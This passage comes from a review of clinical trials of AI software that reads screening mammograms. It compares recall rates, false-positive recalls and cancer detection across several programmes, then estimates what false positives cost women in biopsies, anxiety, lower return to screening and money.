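The AI group had 83 more recalls, with 76 more cancers and seven more false positives. The confidence interval for the false-positive ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.11, so AI is unlikely to have added more than about 1.6 false recalls per 1,000 women.

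The radiologists kept the recall rate low by dismissing most of the software's alarms. The software gave 7.2% of examinations its top score, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group. For the 655 examinations with the very highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9%.

Hernström's team also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that an examination scored low, and that cancer is therefore very unlikely, should hesitate before recalling the woman over a doubtful patch. The trial can't show how well this worked because it changed two things at once. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which by itself should remove some false alarms, while the marks may have added others. The totals may have been nearly equal because these two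 effects cancelled out.

Among women aged 60 and over, the false-positive rate was higher in the AI group. Given the totals for all ages, it must have been slightly lower among younger women. This fits the earlier finding that AI systems produce more false positives in older women, though the trial was not designed to test for a difference by age.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final MASAI results, which add two years of follow-up. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In the laboratory tests of classic CAD, sensitivity and false positives had risen together, as they would if the marks only made readers more willing to recall. In MASAI only sensitivity rose, so the radiologists were better at telling cancer from normal tissue with AI.

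The size of that improvement is less certain. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance). Without AI, most of the additional cancers therefore might not have surfaced within two years, and the women who had them would have been counted as healthy.

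### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

A much larger German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared double reading in which at least one radiologist used the AI system Vara MG with double reading in which neither did. In both groups, a case went to a consensus conference if either reader found it suspicious.

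Vara MG tagged about 60% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that sent an alert only if the radiologist had just judged the examination normal. Unlike the version of Transpara that the UCLA researchers tested, Vara MG used earlier mammograms when they were available.

Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, which distorted the comparison. Some preferred the AI viewer for examinations the software had tagged as normal and their old viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. Eisemann's team therefore reweighted the data to balance the two groups by the software's prediction and by which radiologists had read the examination. The false-positive figures in the table are calculated from the recalls and cancers.

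| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False-positive recalls, raw | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| False-positive recalls, adjusted | 30.7 | 32.6 |

In PRAIM, the AI group had 17% more false recalls than the comparison group before adjustment and 6% fewer after it. The adjustment is defensible because the radiologists who used AI most were probably ones who recalled many women anyway. The AI group contained more examinations tagged as normal, which should have lowered its raw recall rate, yet that rate was higher. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model, and the adjusted difference in recalls (a 2.5% fall) could be due to chance. The study is reasonable evidence that AI did not raise recalls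 much, but weak evidence that it lowered them.

The counts for the safety net don't depend on the adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. After the consensus conferences, 541 of the women with accepted alerts were recalled, and 204 of them had cancer. The other 337 were false recalls, fewer than two for each cancer that the radiologist had been about to pass as normal, which is a ratio few other steps in screening match.

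The normal tags may have reduced recalls less than Eisemann and colleagues suggest. In the raw counts, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women with normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group, where nobody saw the tags. The 1,905 recalls of these women in the AI group led to only 20 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation that cleared all normal-tagged examinations without a human reading, the adjusted recall rate with AI fell to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group's rate, and the detection rate stayed at about 6.7 per 1,000.

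### ScreenTrustCAD: software in place of the second reader

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows most clearly how software can flag more examinations and still reduce recalls. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on the study, which included 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every examination independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case, with access to the software's marks and scores, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with any combination of readers.

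| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI only | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7.4% | 8.9% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Recalled after discussion | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Recalled, no cancer | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI increased the number of flagged examinations by 21% but reduced recalls by 4%. Both changes arise because the programme would no longer flag the examinations that only the second radiologist flagged, and would add those that only the software flagged.

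| Flagged only by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 | 8 |
| AI | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |

The discussion panels recalled 16% of the women whom only the second radiologist had flagged, but 5% of those whom only the software had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the software therefore removed 160 recalls and added 87, while the programme found 11 more cancers. Recalls fell partly because the change removed a human reader's false alarms, which the panels had been more inclined to accept than the software's.

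Recall rates might fall less in a real programme than in ScreenTrustCAD. When only the software had flagged a woman in that trial, the panel knew that two radiologists had judged her images normal. With AI as the second reader, only one radiologist would have done so, and the panel might be less willing to dismiss the flag. Similar caution applies to the "AI only" column, because radiologists still made the final decision on every case in it.

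A Scottish study, GEMINI, recorded the reasons for such dismissals. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study ran the AI system Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. The software flagged 1,345 women whom double reading had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these mammograms again, recalled 55 of the women (4%) and found 11 cancers. Those proportions are almost the same as in Stockholm, although the software and scanners were different.

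For the other 1,290 women, the reviewers gave these reasons for not recalling:

- no notable change since the last mammogram, 53.6%;
- benign features at the marked spot, 30.2%;
- calcified blood vessels, 7.0%;
- scars or other effects of surgery, 2.6%;
- nothing visible, 2.4%;
- an earlier assessment of the same spot had found no cancer, 1.6%.

This is some of the most direct evidence that earlier mammograms help radiologists dismiss AI's false alarms. It comes only from alarms that the two readers had not acted on, so the proportions may differ for other alarms. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

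### AITIC: more recalls in Córdoba

The Spanish trial AITIC went further than the others, because no human read the examinations that the software rated as low risk. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All the examinations also went through standard double reading for comparison. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' reading workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading.

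The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). According to the trial's abstract, recall did not achieve noninferiority, although Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did. Subtracting the cancers leaves a false-positive rate of about 4.2% without AI and 4.8% with it, or roughly six extra false recalls for each extra cancer. Many programmes would accept that ratio, but it is much worse than MASAI's, where the extra cancers came with almost no extra false recalls.

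The most likely reason for the difference is that the Córdoba programme has no arbitration. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier study there, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, that a woman is recalled if either of her two readers asks for it. If each reader independently accepted 2% of the software's false marks, nearly 4% of the marks would lead to a false recall. A panel that overruled three quarters of those recalls would reduce the figure to about 1%. If AITIC kept the programme's usual rule, either reader could recall a woman because of a false mark, and nobody could reverse the decision.

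The readers must also have become more willing to recall. Radiologists read only about 36% of the examinations in the AI strategy, and all the recalls came from that group. For the overall recall rate to rise by 0.7 percentage points, the rate in that group had to rise by at least 1.9 points. The marks may have caused this, but the radiologists may also have expected more cancer once the software had removed the low-risk examinations. That expectation would have been correct, since about 2% of the remaining women had a cancer that the strategy detected.

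All of the 0.7-point increase in the overall recall rate came from ordinary digital mammography, where recall rose by 1.3 percentage points. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports 17,333 examinations with digital mammography and 13,968 with tomosynthesis, so a 1.3-point rise in the first group alone would raise the overall rate by 0.7 points. With tomosynthesis, neither recalls nor cancers found changed significantly.

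Tomosynthesis may have made the marks easier to check. A radiologist can scroll through the slices, see that a marked patch is only overlapping tissue and dismiss it, whereas on a flat image the patch may stay ambiguous until the woman returns for more tests. This would explain the false alarms, but not why the software helped radiologists find more cancers only in digital mammography. The software may have given them less new information when they had tomosynthesis.

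The programme's earlier study casts doubt on both explanations, because it found nearly the opposite. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 women screened in the first year of AI support with the same number screened the year before. Recall rose from 4.9% to 5.7% with tomosynthesis and from 6.2% to 6.6% with digital mammography, though the second increase could be due to chance. AITIC deserves more weight because it was larger and compared the two strategies on the same women, whereas the earlier study's comparison year began in March 2020, as the pandemic was disrupting screening. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of mammography needs confirmation elsewhere.

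By Elías-Cabot and colleagues' own figures, false recalls rose from about 578 to 624, while cancers found rose much faster, from 70 to 108. The share of recalled women who had cancer therefore rose from 10.6% to 14.6%. The researchers argued from this higher share that AI had not increased unnecessary recalls, but the share rose even though there were more false recalls.

### Johns Hopkins: one radiologist with AI

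At Johns Hopkins, one radiologist reads each examination, so no second reader or panel can correct a false alarm. Ambinder's group there compared tomosynthesis screening before and after the centre introduced Transpara 1.7.4-A. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that the recall rate was 12.3% among 21,630 women screened without AI in 2022 and 2023, and 12.8% among 24,520 screened with it in the next two years. Cancer detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000. Neither change was significant.

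A rough calculation from these figures puts the change in recall between a fall of 0.1 percentage points and a rise of 1.1. The study rules out a large increase, but a rise as big as the one in Córdoba would fit the data. Like any before-and-after study, it can't separate the software's effect from other changes at the centre.

The recall rates by risk category show how the radiologists treated the software's opinion.

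| Software's category | Share of examinations | Recalled | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.3% | 8.5% | 0.5 |
| Intermediate | 34.9% | 17.9% | 8.4 |
| Elevated | 3.8% | 35.7% | 98 |

The radiologists recalled only slightly more than a third of the women in the elevated category. But they also recalled about 1,280 women in the low category, about 40% of all recalls, although that category contained only eight of the 171 cancers. Most of the false alarms in that group can't have come from the software, because it had rated those examinations as low risk. If the radiologists had trusted the low scores more, they could have recalled substantially fewer women, but they might have missed some of the eight cancers.

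### The same software in different workflows

The next table compares the results. Most of the false-positive rates are calculated by subtracting cancers from recalls. The PRAIM figures are the adjusted ones.

| Study | Who reads with AI | Panel can overrule | Recall, without → with AI | False-positive recalls, without → with AI | Cancers per 1,000, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One reader, or two for top scores | Yes | 1.9% → 2.1% | 1.4% → 1.5% | 5.0 → 6.4 |
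| PRAIM | Two readers | Yes | 3.8% → 3.7% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One reader plus AI | Yes | 2.9% → 2.8% | 2.5% → 2.3% | 4.5 → 4.7 |
| Córdoba, 2023 | Two readers | No | 5.4% → 6.1% | 4.8% → 5.2% | 5.8 → 9.0 |
| AITIC | Two readers, none for low risk | No | 4.8% → 5.5% | 4.2% → 4.8% | 6.3 → 7.3 |
| Johns Hopkins | One reader | No | 12.3% → 12.8% | 11.6% → 12.1% | 6.7 → 7.0 |

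False-positive recalls stayed level or fell slightly where a panel could overrule an alarm, and rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points where there was no panel, though the rise at Johns Hopkins could be chance. MASAI had a panel, and its apparent rise is almost entirely due to rounding. Differences between AI products can't explain the pattern, because MASAI and all three programmes without a panel used versions of Transpara 1.7. But there are only six studies, two of them from one Spanish city, so some other difference between the programmes might explain it.

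GEMINI avoids that problem because its researchers applied many workflows to the same women, mammograms and software. They ran one workflow live and simulated most of the others. At the threshold used live, the software alone would have recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with about 4.5% for routine double reading. Depending on the workflow, however, the programme's recall rate would have ranged from 12% below the routine rate to 12% above it.

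The live workflow, in which the software was an extra reader after double reading, raised recalls by 11.3%, because the software could add recalls but not cancel them. In the workflow with the 12.2% fall in recalls, an examination that the first reader and the software both classed as normal had no second human reader who could raise a false alarm. That workflow would have found every cancer that routine reading found, with 37% less reading. The researchers' preferred workflow combined the two and left recalls almost unchanged (0.8% lower) while finding 10.4% more cancers.

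These results come mostly from simulations, which assume that radiologists would read the same way if the workflow changed. Routine practice in Denmark gives them some support. De Vries and colleagues cite results from a Danish region where AI reduced reading by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while the number of cancers found rose by one per 1,000 women.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found a similar split when they pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Overall, AI made no difference to recalls (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.15). When AI sorted examinations by how much reading they needed, recalls were 11% lower. When AI replaced one of the readers, the change in recalls ranged from a 7% fall to a 90% rise, calculated from the counts in their tables.

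The 90% rise comes from a German simulation that counted an alarm from either the software or the radiologist as a recall. It left out the consensus conference that would normally follow, so the figure is an upper limit on the rise in recalls. It does show how many alarms a consensus panel would have to review. In two of the pooled simulations that included arbitration, the number of cases sent to arbitration roughly quadrupled. A programme can therefore keep its recall rate steady and still give its arbitrators far more false alarms.

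### Few products, and mostly double reading

MASAI used scanners from one manufacturer and one AI product, in a programme that already recalled only 1.9% of women. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists using a later version of the same product recalled six times the share of women recalled in MASAI. As with classic CAD, national practice affects recall rates far more than the software does. A result from a programme with two readers and a panel may not hold for a radiologist who works alone.

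Study conditions can also be more stable than those in ordinary use. De Vries and colleagues paused changes to the mammography machines during GEMINI because an earlier upgrade at the same centre had disrupted the software's scores. Even so, the software flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in their previous study, and they had no time to recalibrate it.

Like the clinical studies of classic CAD, these trials measured what people decided after seeing the software's output, so they can't replace the comparisons of AI reading alone. ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to such a comparison because its software read the mammograms independently. The software flagged 5.2% of the women without a cancer diagnosis, while at least one of the two radiologists flagged 6.9%. But this compares the software with a pair of readers, and women who weren't recalled had no further tests to confirm that they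 were healthy.

According to Topol, two more randomized trials are under way, one with 140,000 women in Norway and one, PRISM, with 400,000 in the United States. Both use Transpara, so they will add little evidence about other products. PRISM may settle whether AI changes the number of false recalls in a country where most radiologists read alone.

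## What false positives cost: follow-up tests, money and anxiety

In England, screening services recall about 4% of women, and about 77% of those recalled do not have cancer. That makes roughly 65,000 false-positive recalls a year, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. Most of these women need only more images, but some have a biopsy or wait months for a repeat examination.

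### From recall to the all-clear

If the extra mammograms or ultrasound scan show nothing worrying, the woman returns to routine screening. If a finding looks harmless but isn't certain to be, the radiologist may class it as "probably benign" and ask her to come back in six months. If a finding still looks suspicious, she has a biopsy, normally with a needle and occasionally by surgery.

Tosteson, Fryback and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms*, asked 494 American women what had followed their false positives. Within a year, 57% had another mammogram, 29% an ultrasound and 15% a biopsy or needle aspiration.

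*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger American sample of nearly 3 million examinations of 903,495 women from 2005 to 2018. It leaves out first screens, where false positives are more common. The table shows how often a single examination led to each kind of false positive, and the estimated chance of having at least one of that kind in ten years.

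| False-positive result | One examination | Ten years, screened annually | Ten years, screened every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tomosynthesis** | | | |
| Recall | 7.6% | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| Repeat in six months | 1.8% | 16.6% | 10.3% |
| Biopsy recommended | 1.1% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| **Digital mammography** | | | |
| Recall | 9.0% | 56.3% | 38.1% |
| Repeat in six months | 2.1% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
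| Biopsy recommended | 1.2% | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the false-positive recalls ended after extra imaging. About 23% led to a repeat examination in six months, and 13% to 15% led to a biopsy recommendation. The six-month repeats seldom find cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites follow-up data in which about 0.2% of "probably benign" findings proved to be cancer at six months and 0.39% within two years, close to the rate among women in general.

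Dutch radiologists recall far fewer women than American radiologists do, but biopsy a larger share of those they recall. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, followed women screened in the south of the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019. Only about 2% of examinations led to a false-positive recall, but 28.4% of the women falsely recalled had a needle biopsy and 1.8% a surgical one. That is about 6 needless biopsies per 1,000 examinations, compared with 11 or 12 recommendations per 1,000 in the United States. A false recall is therefore more likely to lead to a biopsy in a programme that recalls only the most suspicious cases.

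### How the risk adds up over ten years

The ten-year figures are high because a small risk recurs at every screen. In Ho's data, an annual tomosynthesis examination had a 6.8% chance of a false-positive recall. If the screens were independent, a woman's chance of avoiding a false positive in ten screens would be 0.932 to the tenth power, or 49%, so her chance of at least one would be 51%. Ho and colleagues' more elaborate model gives almost the same answer. Assuming independence again, five examinations two years apart, each with an 8.5% risk, give a 36% chance.

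Adding one percentage point to the risk at each screen would raise the figure for annual screening from 51% to about 56%. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that in Europe about 2.5% of women get a false positive at each screen, and about one in five has had at least one after ten screens. By the same calculation, an extra percentage point would raise the ten-screen risk there from 22% to 30%, a larger proportional increase.

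How often a woman is screened affects her risk of a false recall more than which machine the clinic uses. Screening every two years instead of annually lowered the ten-year risk by 14 to 18 percentage points, while tomosynthesis lowered it by 2 to 7. Since 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended screening every two years from age 40 to 74, but 72% of the examinations in Ho's data were annual.

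With annual screening, tomosynthesis cut the ten-year risk of a false recall by 6.7 percentage points, but the risk of a needless biopsy recommendation by only half a point. The recalls it prevented must mostly have been ones that extra images would have settled anyway. Software's additional recalls may likewise be mostly doubtful cases that need no biopsy. Fenton's 2007 study of classic CAD fits this, with only about 9 extra biopsies for every 100 extra recalls.

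### How long the anxiety lasts

The two best-known surveys of distress reached different conclusions. Tosteson and colleagues telephoned women in the DMIST trial shortly after screening and again a year later. They compared 494 women who had false positives to 534 women of similar age, from the same centres, who had normal mammograms. They measured anxiety with six questions from the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory about how tense or calm a person feels at the moment, scored from 20 to 80.

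At the first interview, the women with false positives averaged 35.2 and the others 32.7. A year later the difference was no longer significant. Both groups also averaged 0.90 at the first interview on the EQ-5D, a general health questionnaire on which 1 is perfect health. But when the researchers asked specifically about the follow-up care, 51% of the women with false positives who answered recalled at least moderate anxiety, and 5% recalled extreme anxiety.

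In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (2013), Brodersen and Siersma followed 272 Danish women with false positives, 174 with breast cancer and 864 with normal results. The women answered the Consequences of Screening in Breast Cancer (COS-BC) questionnaire five times over three years. Its questions, developed from interviews with women who had had false positives, cover topics such as sleep, dejection and worry about breast cancer.

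Before the diagnosis, women with false positives scored 5.8 points higher for anxiety than women with normal results, on a scale from 0 to 18. Women with cancer scored about the same as those with false positives, as one would expect when neither group knew the outcome. The gap between the false-positive and normal groups shrank to 2.4 points a month after the all-clear, 1.1 at six months and 0.9 at three years.

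Brodersen and Siersma found that women with false positives scored worse on all 12 outcomes at three years, and concluded that false positives cause long-term harm. Only four of the differences met their standard of significance, and the difference in anxiety was not one of them. One of the four was in "existential values", a scale that counts any change in outlook, including a greater sense of well-being. A high score therefore shows that the experience affected a woman, but not necessarily for the worse.

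### Why the surveys disagree

*Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests that the different questionnaires may explain the conflict. A woman can score low on a general anxiety test yet still dread her next mammogram.

An older Norwegian study supports this explanation because it found both results in the same women. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women with false positives and 152 with normal results 18 months after screening. Anxiety about breast cancer was more common after a false positive (29% against 13%), but the two groups reported the same quality of life. Most women who had a false positive remembered it as one of many minor stresses, although seven called it the worst thing they had ever experienced.

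The timing of the interviews probably matters less. Brodersen and Siersma questioned every recalled woman before her further tests, while Tosteson's American team interviewed only about half of theirs before the all-clear. But in Tosteson's study, the women still waiting averaged 36 points and those already cleared averaged 35, so late interviews can't explain much of the difference.

Recalled women were also more likely to have cancer in the Danish sample (39%) than in the United States (4.4%, according to Ho and colleagues). Danish women had more reason to be frightened by a recall, and were less likely to know someone who had been recalled and did not have cancer. This could have made their distress greater and longer-lasting, though neither survey tested it.

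The Danish and American studies disagree less about lasting effects than their conclusions suggest. The Danish anxiety gap at three years was about 5% of the scale. The American averages at one year were 34 and 33, and with about 500 women in each group, the study could easily have missed a small lasting difference. Neither team measured the women's anxiety before screening, so some of the gap might have existed already.

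*Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening* (2023) extends the Danish follow-up to 12 to 14 years. Women with false positives again scored higher on average on every outcome (now 14), but the difference was statistically significant only for existential values. Any effect that remains after so long is too small or too rare for this study to establish.

Averages can hide a minority of women who suffer badly. ecancer's *High proportion of women experience anxiety following false positive screening mammography* describes a Swedish study that enrolled 399 women immediately after recall. Of these women, 83% reported anxiety and 53% had trouble sleeping, according to Medical Xpress' *False-positive mammogram result traumatic for most women, study finds* (2015). Medical Xpress' *False-positive mammogram results linked to spike in anxiety prescriptions* (2017) reports that women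 in the United States with false positives started medication for anxiety or depression at a rate 10% to 20% higher than women who got an immediate all-clear. If 5% of women would have started such medication anyway, that increase would mean another 5 to 10 women in every 1,000.

Getting the all-clear sooner may not prevent the longer-lasting effects. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) found no significant difference between women in the Danish cohort who got the all-clear at the recall visit and those who waited longer, some for more than 120 days. But the study had only 272 women spread over four waiting times, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

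### Whether women come back for screening

Women who have had a false positive are more likely than average to develop breast cancer later, so a false positive does more harm if it puts them off screening. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer* (Sardini, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2023) puts their later risk at two to four times that of women with normal results.

The largest study of whether women return to screening after a false positive is *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024), led by Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis. It covered 3.5 million American mammograms from 2005 to 2017. After a normal result, 76.9% of women returned within 9 to 30 months. The adjusted share was 1.9 percentage points lower after a false positive that needed only extra imaging, 10.0 points lower after one that led to a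 biopsy recommendation and 15.9 points lower after one that led to a recommendation to return in six months.

Surprisingly, a six-month repeat seems to put women off screening more than a biopsy does, perhaps because a biopsy usually settles the question while a woman told to come back in six months has to live with the doubt. Some of the missing women may also have continued to have mammograms as patients under observation, which would not count as screening.

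In the Netherlands, 83.6% of women who had only imaging after a false positive returned to the screening programme within three years, compared with 76.1% after a needle biopsy and 70.0% after a surgical one. When Voogd's team also counted women who had follow-up in a hospital, the figures were 91.2%, 91.6% and 93.6%. After a biopsy, more women had their follow-up in a hospital instead of the screening programme, but there was no sign that biopsy made them avoid mammography.

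This explanation may not account for the whole American drop in return rates. Miglioretti told AuntMinnie, in *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results*, that when her team followed women for five years, those given a six-month recommendation were still the least likely to return. Some could have gone to clinics outside the research network, where the study could not track them.

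The effect on attendance looks smaller in Sweden, where 84.6% of women attended their next screen after a false positive, compared with 86.5% of women without one, according to AJMC's *Swedish Study Links False-Positive Mammograms to Elevated Breast Cancer Risk* (2024). In Bologna, 80.2% of women returned after a false positive, according to *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021). That is close to the Dutch 81.2%, but without the attendance rate among women with normal results, neither figure shows whether the false positive made a difference.

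Some of the variation between countries therefore comes from differences in what researchers count as returning, how long they wait and whom they compare. Medical practice also contributes, because nearly a quarter of American false recalls are followed by the six-month repeat, which had the largest effect in Miglioretti's study.

Women's stated plans are a poor guide to whether they will return for screening. In Tosteson's survey, 26% of women with false positives said they were now more likely to have screening, compared with 14% of the others. But 94% of both groups planned a mammogram within two years. In Miglioretti's study, only 77% returned even after a normal result. The women in Tosteson's survey had also volunteered for a screening trial, so they were probably keener on screening than most.

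### Money

Wang and colleagues, citing earlier research, put the cost of false-positive mammograms in the United States at about $2.8 billion a year. Their review wrongly states that about 0.5% of recalled American women have cancer. The correct figure is 4.4%, and 0.5% is the share of all screened women who have cancer.

If American women have 30 to 40 million screening mammograms a year and a tenth of them produce a false positive, the total works out to roughly $700 to $930 per false positive. This average combines many cheap extra images with a few expensive biopsies. It leaves out the woman's own time and worry, which may matter a great deal to her. When Tosteson's team offered a choice between a mammogram with fewer false positives and one that squeezed the breast less, about 80% of women chose fewer false positives.

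Economists who assess AI screening usually build a model that moves simulated women between states of health year by year. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, used one to compare AI-assisted reading with ordinary double reading. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, built another for Singapore. The best-known British estimate comes from Hill, Roadevin and colleagues (2024), who calculated in *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening* that letting AI decide how often each woman is screened would bring a net benefit of £60 million to £85 million. That estimate does not show what false alarms from AI reading would cost a programme.

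The result of any such model depends partly on how it treats distress. The economic analysis of DMIST subtracted nothing for the distress of a false positive, and Tosteson and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the EQ-5D detected no loss of health. But that questionnaire has only three levels for anxiety and depression combined, so it could easily miss a few weeks of distress. Suppose each of 1,000 false positives reduced a woman's quality of life by 5% for one month. The total loss would be about four years of healthy life, which a model that follows DMIST would count as zero.

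### One percentage point among 100,000 women

By one estimate, the false-positive recall rate rose from 8% to 9% with classic CAD. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, the same increase would mean about 1,000 more false recalls. The table shows the estimated consequences.

| Consequence of 1,000 more false recalls | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat examinations in six months | 230 | Ho and colleagues |
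| Biopsies, United States | 90 to 145 | Fenton's 2007 study; Ho and colleagues |
| Biopsies, Netherlands | 300 | Voogd and colleagues |
| Cost of follow-up, United States | $0.7 to $0.9 million | Wang and colleagues, with the assumptions above |
| Women with at least moderate anxiety about the follow-up | 400 to 500 | Tosteson and colleagues |
| Additional women anxious about breast cancer after 18 months | 160 | Gram and colleagues |
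| Fewer women returning to screening | 20 to 60 | AJMC for Sweden; Miglioretti's study for the United States |

The figure of 160 comes from a small study, and the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 260. The upper figure for women who don't return combines Miglioretti's results with the mix of follow-up tests in Ho's data. Some of those women may still have mammograms elsewhere.

The estimates of distress come from false positives in general, because none of these surveys reported recalls prompted by software separately. Women flagged by software may react differently, because more of them, at least at UCLA, had already had breast cancer. A woman with that history might find a recall much more distressing, or might be more used to extra tests. Tosteson's survey can't show which is more likely, because DMIST excluded women who had had a lumpectomy for breast cancer.

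Whether the 1,000 false recalls are worthwhile depends on how many more cancers the programme finds. The Spanish trial AITIC had about six extra false recalls for each extra cancer detected. At that ratio, a programme with 1,000 extra false recalls would find more than 160 additional cancers, with less than one needless biopsy and about $5,000 in follow-up costs, at American prices, per additional cancer. In Fenton's 2007 study of classic CAD, the ratio was about 156 to one, so the programme would find only six additional cancers, at about $125,000 each.

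A programme that accepts 20 false recalls per extra cancer would need to find 50 more cancers among its 100,000 women. The AITIC result is well above that threshold, even if two thirds of the additional cancers would never have harmed the women.
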